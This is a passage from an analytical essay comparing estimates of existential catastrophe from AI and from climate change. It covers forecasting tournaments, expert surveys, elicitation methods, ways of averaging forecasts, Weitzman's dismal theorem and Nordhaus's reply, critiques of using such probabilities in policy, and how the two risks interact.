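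Todd scored more recent AI forecasts in October 2026 and found that most were again too low. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders were the exception and were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but his own forecast was also too low. He had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

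The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent and experts put it at 9 percent.

### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median estimate was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures were between the superforecasters' and the experts'.

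The organisers then asked the same people for the risk of extinction again, this time as "1 in X". They first showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a death from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

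At least one set of answers must be badly wrong, and the low set isn't obviously the better one. In the geological record, lava floods of the kind linked to mass extinctions occur about once every 20 to 30 million years, so the chance of one by 2100 is very roughly 1 in 300,000. That is about 50 times the graduates' figure for extinction from *all* causes. Their figure could be right only if such a flood would almost never kill everyone, and if nuclear war, pandemics and AI added almost nothing to the risk.

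A follow-up suggests where the low numbers came from. When the organisers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger said that these people may be very poor at judging small probabilities, or that they may have been using the bottom of the scale to say that the risk is tiny, in which case "1 in 30 million" was not an estimate in the ordinary sense.

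Percentages have a similar problem, because people mostly see them between 1 and 99. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of AI causing extinction. When asked whether that meant a zero percent chance, she said no, maybe 15 percent.

A 2026 result also suggests that the graduates' 2 percent overstated their worry. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, members of the public gave a 35 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent. It would be odd for the public to be half as worried as superforecasters about a moderate disaster but five times as worried about extinction, the ratio in the 2022 survey. The samples and years differ, so this is only weak evidence.

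Changing the format affected the ratios between risks much less than their levels. AI extinction was 40 percent of the total in the first survey (2 out of 5) and 50 percent in the second (15 out of 30). If people's answers for climate change shifted in the same way, comparing the two risks within one format could be informative even if neither number is. The comparison would not be informative if both risks were at the bottom of the list, where every risk looks equal. A ratio between one risk given as a percentage and another given as odds would be worthless.

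The experiment changed both the format and the list of examples, so nobody can tell which had more effect. Commenters on the institute's announcement proposed testing them separately, for instance by giving rare examples in percentages or by asking for odds beside common examples such as rolling a die.

The experiment is weaker evidence about experts, because as of September 2024 nobody had tried it on them. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, since most experts already have considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The tournament offers some support for this, because the percentage format did not stop superforecasters from putting the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001 percent. But another commenter replied that an effect much smaller than 600,000-fold could still matter. A tenfold fall would lower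 the AI experts' estimate from 3 percent to 0.3 percent, below the superforecasters' current estimate.

Researchers can test formats on small probabilities with known answers. Karger tried one on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She first put the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting at less than 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, and Karger thought the true figure was around 1 in 50,000. The example improved her forecast, which is some reason to think the graduates' examples did more than distract them. Pavel Atanasov was leading a larger study, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate forecasts of rare events. A year later, the institute still listed methods for improving such forecasts among its forthcoming work.

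*Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) concerns conditional chains and lists of scenarios. It reanalyses earlier experiments in which people judged an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every pathway to it, and finds that a small group who gave extremely low answers produced much of the effect. A small group cannot explain the result with the graduates, because the median moved so far that a large share of them must have changed their answers.

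### Surveys of AI researchers and safety leaders

Most published figures for P(doom) come from surveys, which take minutes to complete rather than months. The largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), surveyed 2,778 people in the autumn of 2023. All had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, so the sample is of AI researchers in general, not of people who study risk.

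Different random groups of respondents answered different versions of the extinction question. One version, with 1,321 answers, asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. This version set no end date, so the 5 percent is not directly comparable with a forecast for 2100. About 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to something as bad as extinction.

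The survey also shows that wording affects experts' answers. Respondents asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a combined answer of 2047, while those asked about every *occupation* gave 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the dates should be close. On the task question, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the date 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. This factor of two is tiny compared with the effect on the graduates, but the questions were about the respondents' own field, and none involved very small probabilities.

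*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, early 2026) still relies on the 2023 survey as the latest large one. It also notes that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to show how well calibrated anyone is. Smaller and newer surveys mostly show how much the estimates depend on who is asked.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
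| Superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the XPT, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Nearly the same as for AI researchers | 40–60% |

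The safety leaders were 59 attendees of a summit on existential security who agreed to have their answers published. Their estimates ran from 5 to 95 percent. People rarely become leaders in AI safety unless they think AI is dangerous, and one attendee complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put the probability of extinction below 10 percent but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, while another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still shaped it.

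*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the Harvard figures, which were collected before the event began. The audience picked a range instead of typing a number, and the question's wording had a small addition, but the main difference is surely that they had chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

Selection can also bias estimates downward. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who know least worry least. Reading about safety may make researchers worry more, but those who are already worried also have more reason to read about it, so the finding does not show that an informed researcher would agree with those at the summit.

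*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes putting the researchers' question to 241 models from 33 developers instead of to people. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among people. This agreement is weak evidence because the models learned from much of the same text, which no doubt included much of Ord's writing.

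The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts is more useful for the comparison, because the same people forecast both AI catastrophe and catastrophe from any cause. In May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. For a catastrophe from any cause, the median was 15 percent given rapid progress. The institute also calculated each expert's own ratio, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid case and 30 percent in the slow one. The rest of the risk covers climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes. These answers therefore make AI catastrophe much more likely than climate catastrophe if progress is rapid. If progress is slow, the ranking depends on how the experts would have divided the remaining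 70 percent, which they did not say.

### How climate scientists question experts

Climate scientists also turn to judgement where their models are weak, and ice sheets are the standard example. In a 2019 study, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 specialists how much Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level. The study used structured expert judgement, a method the mathematician Roger Cooke developed to give more weight to people who prove good at stating their own uncertainty.

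The experts first answer calibration questions, to which the analyst knows the answer and they do not. For each, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5 percent chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5 percent chance that it is above the high one. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find the truth below the range once, in its lower half nine times, in its upper half nine times and above it once. The calibration score is the chance that such an expert would do at least this badly through bad luck:

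score = P(χ² > 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)),

where N is the number of questions, the sᵢ are the shares that actually fell in the four intervals, the pᵢ are the expected shares (5, 45, 45 and 5 percent), and χ² has three degrees of freedom. An expert whose counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1. With counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, the score is about 0.1, and with 5 in each interval it is about 0.0001. The analyst multiplies this by a second score for how narrow the ranges are, so that nobody can win by giving uselessly wide ones. The products become the experts' weights.

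For warming of 5°C by 2100, the weighted answers gave a middle estimate of 51 centimetres of sea-level rise from the ice sheets and a 5 percent chance of more than 178 centimetres. The upper figure is the useful one for assessing catastrophic risk, but researchers could not estimate it confidently with the ice models of the time.

The XPT's 38 resolved questions are loosely equivalent to the calibration questions. Weighting participants by their scores on them would probably have changed the median risk estimates very little, because accuracy had almost no relation to views on risk. Neither set of questions tests knowledge of 2100, but the calibration questions are at least about ice, while the XPT's cover topics such as the price of hydrogen and AI benchmarks, which are only distantly related to the end of civilisation.

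For tipping points, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues (2009) let 43 scientists give a range of probabilities, rather than a single precise number, for each of five possible changes, including a collapse of the Atlantic circulation and dieback of the Amazon. Combining the ranges cautiously, they put the chance of triggering at least one change at no less than 16 percent for warming of 2 to 4°C above the level of 2000, and 56 percent for greater warming. People forecasting AI catastrophe could give ranges too, and Carlsmith's low and high values are close to this.

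These studies estimate only the early consequences of warming, such as metres of sea-level rise or the loss of a forest. Mach's panel assessed a later consequence, armed conflict, but no comparable study includes specialists' estimates of the chance that warming kills a tenth of humanity. Expert elicitation is better for climate than for AI mainly on questions that AI forecasters do not have to answer.

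The UN climate panel has also standardised its vocabulary. Its authors may use the following terms only for the stated probabilities.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

"Extremely likely" means a probability of at least 95 percent, and "extremely unlikely" means at most 5 percent. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Authors normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is fairly high, which is one reason the panel offers no probability for a collapse of civilisation. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers tend to place the terms too close to 50 percent, for example by reading "very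 unlikely" as more probable than intended. They also found that printing the numbers beside the words reduces this error.

The vocabulary suits forecasts of temperature and sea level, where the interesting probabilities are seldom below 1 percent, but it is much too coarse for existential risk. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers Ord's 0.1 percent for climate change, the 0.01 percent in the 2015 Global Challenges report, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI and the graduates' 1 in 15 million, although the largest of these is more than 50,000 times the smallest.

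## Averages, extreme tails and how far the numbers can be trusted

The superforecasters in the XPT gave a median probability of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, but their 88 answers varied widely. Excluding zeros, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the 29 AI experts gave answers between 1 in 1,000 and near-certainty, and two gave answers far below that range. The experts' answers on extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude.

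Some of this spread means little, since forecasters who write 1 in a billion and 1 in a trillion are both saying it won't happen. The middle half of the answers is a better guide. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that for AI experts it ran from 0.25 to 12 percent for the risk by 2100. A quarter of the superforecasters gave more than 1 percent, and another quarter gave answers too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph.

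### Three ways to average

Suppose five forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 50 percent. The median is the middle answer, 0.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, or 10.2 percent. For the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability *p* to odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root:

(0.00001 × 0.0001 × 0.001 × 0.0101 × 1)^(1/5) = 0.0016, or about 0.16 percent.

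The three summaries respond very differently when one person changes an extreme answer.

| Summary | Original answers | If 50% becomes 90% | If 0.001% becomes 0.0000001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Arithmetic mean | 10.2% | 18.2% | 10.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | 0.25% | 0.025% |

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the five has the right probability and nobody can tell which. Then there is a 1 in 5 chance that the risk is 50 percent, and that alone makes the overall risk at least 10 percent. The geometric mean of odds suits people who have read the same evidence and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the geometric mean doubles too, which the arithmetic mean generally does not. But a single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and some XPT participants answered zero. Using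 the median requires assuming only that the middle person is a sensible guide, and it isn't affected by how extreme the others are.

Headlines mostly use the median. The XPT's 0.38 percent and 3 percent are medians. So is the 5 percent from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the mean was three times as high.

The choice of average can decide a comparison with climate change. Suppose the same five people put the risk of a climate catastrophe at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 percent. The median estimates for the two risks are then equal, but the AI risk is 1.8 times the climate risk by the geometric mean of odds and 59 times by the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean is better for deciding how much to fear AI, because forecasters who differ this much probably have different pictures of the world, and one of those pictures may be right. However, one forecaster's estimate accounts for 98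 percent of the AI mean, so the analyst needs a reason to take that person as seriously as the rest.

### A chain of distributions

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied a similar argument to every step of a conditional chain. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumes AGI arrives. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7 percent. Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, drawing the answer to each step from a randomly chosen respondent. Their geometric mean of odds was about 1.6 percent, and roughly half were below 3 percent.

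The result is so much lower because a high probability at one step cannot make up for a low one at another. Four steps at 60 percent and one at 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth step at 100 percent does not raise the product. Bates concluded that means are misleading here. The risk is probably low, with a small chance that it is very high, so a figure between the two does not describe either case.

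The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. If a coin toss had decided whether the galaxy would contain a million civilisations or only ours, the average would be half a million, but seeing no aliens would be unsurprising because there was a 50% chance that we would be alone. The average misleads here because the question is whether there are *any* aliens, not how many to expect.

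That reasoning does not carry over so easily to AI, where the uncertain quantity is itself a probability. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3 or 33 percent, the risk before the toss is 18 percent, which is the arithmetic mean. Bates's own results show the difficulty. In 7.6 percent of the artificial forecasts the risk was above 35 percent, and those forecasts alone imply an overall risk of at least

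0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7 percent,

which is already more than 1.6 percent. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 was 9.65 percent.

Mixing different people's answers also assumes that each person's answers are independent of one another. Suppose an optimist gives each of six steps 10 percent and a pessimist gives each 99 percent. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001 percent and 94 percent, with a mean of 47 percent. If an analyst shuffles the answers between them, the mean falls to 2.6 percent, because almost every combination includes at least one of the optimist's 10 percent answers. To check how much this mattered, Bates multiplied each respondent's own answers together. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6 to 2.3 percent, and the arithmetic mean rose from under 10 to 17.3 percent.

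The low figure also depends on a few people's answers. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenths of the answers to each step, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7 percent.

Bates's practical advice is more reliable than the 1.6 percent figure. Suppose your house has a 10 percent chance of burning down each year, and you learn that the risk is 50 percent if a certain careless electrician wired it and 1 percent if anyone else did. The right price for insurance hasn't changed, but it is now well worth finding out who did the wiring. In Bates's results, the step that best separated dangerous worlds from safe ones was whether people could contain an AI that sought power. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about roughly the same premise.

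### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Climate economists had a similar argument about extremes more than a decade earlier. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that the least likely outcomes could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He called this result the dismal theorem. His argument has four steps.

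1. Extra consumption is worth more to people who have less. With a common setting for this effect, one more unit is worth 100 times as much to a society that has lost 90 percent of its consumption, and 10,000 times as much to one that has lost 99 percent.
2. If economists knew how widely the possible outcomes were spread, they could use a normal curve. Its extremes become improbable so quickly that ruin adds little to the total.
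3. They do not know the spread, and have to estimate it from a limited number of studies. Averaging over every spread that the evidence allows turns the normal curve into one with a fat tail, known as Student's t. An outcome five times the curve's scale from the centre has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million on a normal curve. On a t curve with five degrees of freedom, roughly what a handful of studies would give, it is about 1 in 500.
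4. Further and further out, the value of an extra unit grows faster than its probability shrinks. The sum never settles, so there is no limit to what society should give up today to guarantee one more unit of consumption in the future.

More studies make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes it thin enough.

Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which society cannot survive. He based that minimum on how much society would pay to survive. If survival is worth 100 times present consumption, the minimum is about 1 percent of today's level. If it is worth 1,000 times, the minimum is 0.1 percent, and the value of an extra unit of consumption at the minimum rises a hundredfold. The result is finite, but it depends on the value placed on survival, and nobody knows what that value should be.

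His temperatures were rough, as he said himself, but the theorem does not depend on them. From 22 studies of climate sensitivity, he took a 5 percent chance that doubling carbon dioxide would cause more than 7°C of warming. He then added the greenhouse gases that warming releases from soils and permafrost, which raised the 7°C to 11.5°C. In the argument he rounded this to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C within about two centuries, with a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. Climate scientists now put a 5 percent chance on doubling causing more than about 5°C, down from 7°C, and the same adjustment raises that to about 7°C.

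### Nordhaus's reply

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. For example, officials deciding how far from a fault line people may build might plan first for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 and in 10,000. Tail dominance is weak if the safe distance grows but eventually levels off, so that rare earthquakes matter but the officials can still choose a distance. In strong tail dominance, the kind in the dismal theorem, the distance keeps growing and no best policy exists.

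A fat tail is not enough to produce the strong kind. Nordhaus lets the probability density of very low consumption *c* be proportional to *c*ᵏ, where a small *k* means a fatter tail, and uses α for how steeply the value of consumption rises as people become poorer. Expected welfare is finite when

k + 2 > α.

It is finite with α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5, but not with α = 3.5 and *k* = 1. Whether it is finite therefore depends on an assumption about values as well as on the evidence about climate.

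Nordhaus also thinks that assumption is absurd at the extreme. If deflecting an asteroid that would end all consumption cost $10 trillion, the usual welfare function would imply that society should pay however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them is prohibitively expensive. Baum, who agrees with Weitzman that extremes are important, also objects that a society that consumes nothing is dead, so its welfare should be zero, not minus infinity. Weitzman's version with a minimum level already sets the value of death at zero, so this criticism applies only to his simpler version.

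Nordhaus also looked for fat tails in the evidence. Ancient climates put a high but secure upper limit on climate sensitivity, and past collapses in countries' consumption do not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. He concluded that nobody had found a "loaded gun". The consumption evidence is the weaker of the two, because none of those collapses happened in a world several degrees hotter than today's.

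Weitzman responded in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* in March 2009. Weitzman (2011) described himself as "far more committed" to the basic ideas about fat tails than to his particular mathematics. That seems the right position to fall back on. Nordhaus's asteroid example is a good reason to reject an infinite result, but Nordhaus agrees that rare outcomes can have a large effect on the best policy.

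### Whether the theorem applies to AI

The third step, about learning from limited evidence, applies to AI at least as well as to climate change. Weitzman had 22 studies of climate sensitivity, but nobody has comparable measurements of how likely people are to lose control of superhuman AI.

The fourth step fits AI less well because it needs a scale on which damage can always get worse, as it can with temperature. Baum describes most global risks, including climate change, as a range of scenarios from moderate to extreme, but treats runaway AI as an exception in which total destruction is unavoidable. On that view, the main uncertainty about AI is the chance of one terrible outcome, and however uncertain that chance is, it can't exceed 100 percent. The loss can still grow without limit if the analyst puts an unlimited value on humanity's survival, but the climate calculation must then use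 the same value.

For this reason the theorem can't show that climate change is the greater risk. If both risks have some chance of reducing consumption to zero, and zero is infinitely bad, both expected losses are infinite and nobody can rank them. If the analyst sets a minimum level of consumption and gives survival a very large but finite value, the ranking depends mostly on which risk is more likely to push consumption below that minimum. The argument is a reason to pay attention to AI as well as to unlikely climate outcomes.

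### The case against using AI probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard the AI numbers altogether. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that an unjustified probability doesn't provide one. They know of only three ways to justify a probability, and find that each fails for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. People have proposed the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as precedents, but none of these is evidence about losing control of a superintelligent machine. Another way is to deduce the probability from a reliable theory. That works for asteroids, because physicists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones and calculate how much dust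 a large one would raise. Nobody has such a theory of technology and government, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgement. In other fields, a good track record could support that judgement.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show skill at forecasting catastrophes of this kind. They give the example of two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before we could be confident which was better.

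That number is too high because it was calculated for two forecasters predicting different events, where luck obscures the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. Researchers could find 1,000 such questions about storms and equipment failures. The stronger part of the argument is that they would still have no reason to think that skill at forecasting storms carries over to AI.

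Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens can never recover, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a figure near the top of their range. But they say in a footnote that such a rule rewards reporting the mean of the range. When the possibilities are very uneven, the mean is well above the middle, but it is also the correct probability, so this part of the inflation may not be a mistake.

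Hickman (2024), then a technical product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting a number on a belief makes people accountable, because others can see who keeps getting AI progress right. She also argues that numbers can supplement scenarios and verbal predictions. Accountability is a good reason to forecast AI progress, and Narayanan and Kapoor also support such forecasts. It is a weaker reason to forecast extinction, because accuracy in the XPT so far has had no connection with participants' views on the long-run risk.

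A reader commenting below the essay asks a harder question. If nobody can estimate the risk, how can Narayanan and Kapoor be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse? They want policies that are worth having even if the risk is negligible, and the reader would also want those policies to be worth having if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but is not evidence that the risk is small.

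A probability of AI catastrophe can be useful if the forecaster specifies a policy and estimates the risk under it. Another reader doubts that such a probability has a clear meaning and concludes that it is useless, because there is no obvious world without AI safety work to start from. AI companies already work on making their systems controllable, since customers want products that do what they ask. The reader contrasts this with climate risk, where an estimate can start from a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions, because a company gains almost nothing from cutting its own. But the climate baseline is also less clear than it seems, since people now buy solar panels simply because they are cheap.

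Narayanan and Kapoor's standard would also rule out most of the climate estimates. Physics can justify a probability of passing 3°C, but there is no set of similar cases and no accepted theory for estimating the chance that a hotter world loses its governments and never recovers. Anyone who rejects the AI experts' 3 percent on these grounds should also reject Ord's 1 in 1,000 for climate change. They would then have no ratio, so they couldn't conclude that climate catastrophe is the more likely of the two.

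### The chance that the calculation is wrong

A very small probability has a further weakness. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, a scientist who calculates a risk of one in a billion has really calculated the risk *if the argument is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

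Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. The lower limit on the risk is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a flaw. People sometimes overstate this limit by claiming that a risk can't be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. For example, dropping a pencil would still be safe even if a proof of its safety contained an error.

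Flaws in scientific arguments are common enough to matter when estimating very small risks. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In 1954, the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced a 15-megaton explosion instead of the predicted 4 to 8 megatons, because the designers' model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. One safety argument for a particle collider in New York needed about 30 steps to show that the risk was below 2 in a billion a year. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed that the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than the argument assumed, since nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. *Judicial Review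 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who put collider risks below 1 in 10⁴⁰, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

This correction affects the climate estimate much more than the AI estimate. John Halstead's models give a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that climate change directly causes extinction. If there is a 1 percent chance that the models leave out something important, and a 1 percent chance of extinction if they do, the risk becomes about 1 in 9,000. An AI estimate of 10 percent barely changes under the same assumptions, so the ratio of AI risk to climate risk falls from 10,000 to about 900.

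The two values of 1 percent are invented, and they could not have come from Halstead's models. As Narayanan and Kapoor argue about AI, no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong, so a forecaster who allows for error must guess. To improve the guess, Ord and colleagues recommend using several arguments that do not share assumptions, because a catastrophe could then happen only if all of them failed.

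### Ranges, imprecise probabilities and robust rankings

One alternative to a single number is a range, such as the 0.25 to 12 percent that covers the middle half of the AI experts' answers. Philosophers and statisticians use a stricter version called imprecise probability, which represents a person's belief as a set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. Someone whose set runs from 1 to 10 percent would pay up to $1 for a ticket worth $100 if the event happens, and would sell that ticket for $10 or more. At prices in between, they need not buy or sell. Baum notes that, on some theories, no probability distribution can be specified when uncertainty is deep enough. Weitzman's third step would then be impossible, because it averages over a distribution of possible spreads.

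Imprecise estimates can still rank two risks if every estimate of one is higher than every estimate of the other. The AI estimates used here run from the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to Ord's 10 percent, and the climate estimates from Halstead's 0.001 percent to Ord's 0.1 percent. The comparison is rough because these figures mix extinction with existential catastrophe. The ratio of AI risk to climate risk ranges from about 4 (0.38 ÷ 0.1) to 10,000 (10 ÷ 0.001). AI risk is therefore higher throughout these ranges, but how much higher is almost completely unknown.

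The result depends on which estimates count as reasonable. David Thorstad's estimate of one in five million for power-seeking AI is below every climate figure in the range, and many of the superforecasters' lowest answers probably are too. The ranking is even less certain for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. For the closest outcome it covers, the 2015 Global Challenges report gives a probability of 5 percent for climate change and 0 to 10 percent for AI.

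Reporting a separate range of estimates for each risk can also make a ranking look weaker than it is, because people who rate one risk as high tend to rate the others as high too. If everyone thinks an AI catastrophe is ten times as likely as a climate catastrophe but they disagree widely about both probabilities, the two ranges can overlap, and an analyst who sees only the ranges can't tell which risk is greater. Comparing each person's two answers avoids this problem. The XPT could have produced 169 such pairs if it had included a question about climate change.

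## How each risk changes the other

Suppose that by 2060 two nuclear-armed neighbours depend on the same shrinking river. After several failed harvests, both put their forces on alert and let AI systems assess incoming threats, because people would be too slow. One system mistakes a satellite fault for a launch, the government using it fires, and a billion people die. A table of risks could list those deaths under climate change, AI or war, so it could count them three times if specialists in all three fields include them, or omit them if each specialist leaves them to the others. Ord's table, for example, might leave this war out of both its climate row and its row for unaligned AI, since warming did not cause the deaths directly and the AI's mistake did not come from misaligned goals.

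### Direct risks and risk factors

A danger can be both a direct risk, which causes a catastrophe by itself, and a risk factor, which makes other catastrophes more likely. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord proposed measuring both roles by how much the total risk would fall if the danger did not exist. He guessed that a guarantee against war between great powers would remove about a tenth of the total risk, which he put at 1 in 6. That reduction of 1.7 percentage points is about 17 times his estimate of the direct risk from climate change.

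*A critique of The Precipice* imagines one person who puts AI first because its probability is highest, and another who puts nuclear war first partly because it would leave humanity more exposed to other dangers. The critique finds no clear way to weigh these considerations together. Ord's measure allows this comparison because both can be expressed as percentage points of total risk, although someone still has to guess the points. Ord also warned that, because almost everything affects existential risk a little, people can use the idea to justify whatever they already wanted to work on.

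*Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a United Nations report by Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), treats both AI and climate change as risk factors. It includes a survey of experts on which of 302 officially listed hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. All 26 respondents who assessed international armed conflict thought it could, while opinion on flash floods split 38 to 39. Neither AI nor climate change was on the list, and respondents named both as missing. The report describes climate change as an amplifier that disrupts food supplies, makes pandemics more likely and leaves less money for dealing with unrelated dangers. Stauffer and colleagues think AI could worsen wars and pandemics, and also consider it an existential risk in its own right. The survey measured agreement among experts rather than probability, so it does not show how large either effect is.

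### Three questions about the same war

The next table gives the probability of a catastrophic war this century under each combination of two causes. **All the numbers are invented.**

| Severe climate stress | AI in military command | Chance of this combination | Chance of war if it occurs | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30% | 1% | 0.3% |
| Yes | No | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |
| No | Yes | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
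| Yes | Yes | 20% | 6% | 1.2% |

The total chance of war is 2.5 percent. How much of it belongs to climate change depends on the question.

An analyst might ask how likely war is with climate stress present. The second and fourth rows give 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6 percent. But some of those wars would have happened without the stress. To find out how many, the analyst can remove climate stress and leave everything else alone. Military AI is then present half the time, and the chance of war is

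0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.5 percent,

so removing the stress lowers the risk by 1 point. A third approach assigns each war to the cause that came last. Warming builds up over decades and a command system can fail in minutes, so this rule would probably assign every war in the fourth row to AI.

| Question | Climate stress | Military AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is war with this cause present? | 1.6% | 1.8% | 3.4% |
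| How far would the risk fall without it? | 1.0 points | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
| How likely is a war in which it came last? | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

The first row adds up to more than the total risk because it counts wars with both causes twice. The second row adds up to 2.1 points, but removing both causes would lower the risk by only 1.5 points, to 1 percent. The row double counts wars that need both causes, since removing either cause would prevent them. Only the last row counts each war once. Together with the 0.3 percent risk of a war with neither cause, it adds up to the total risk of 2.5 percent.

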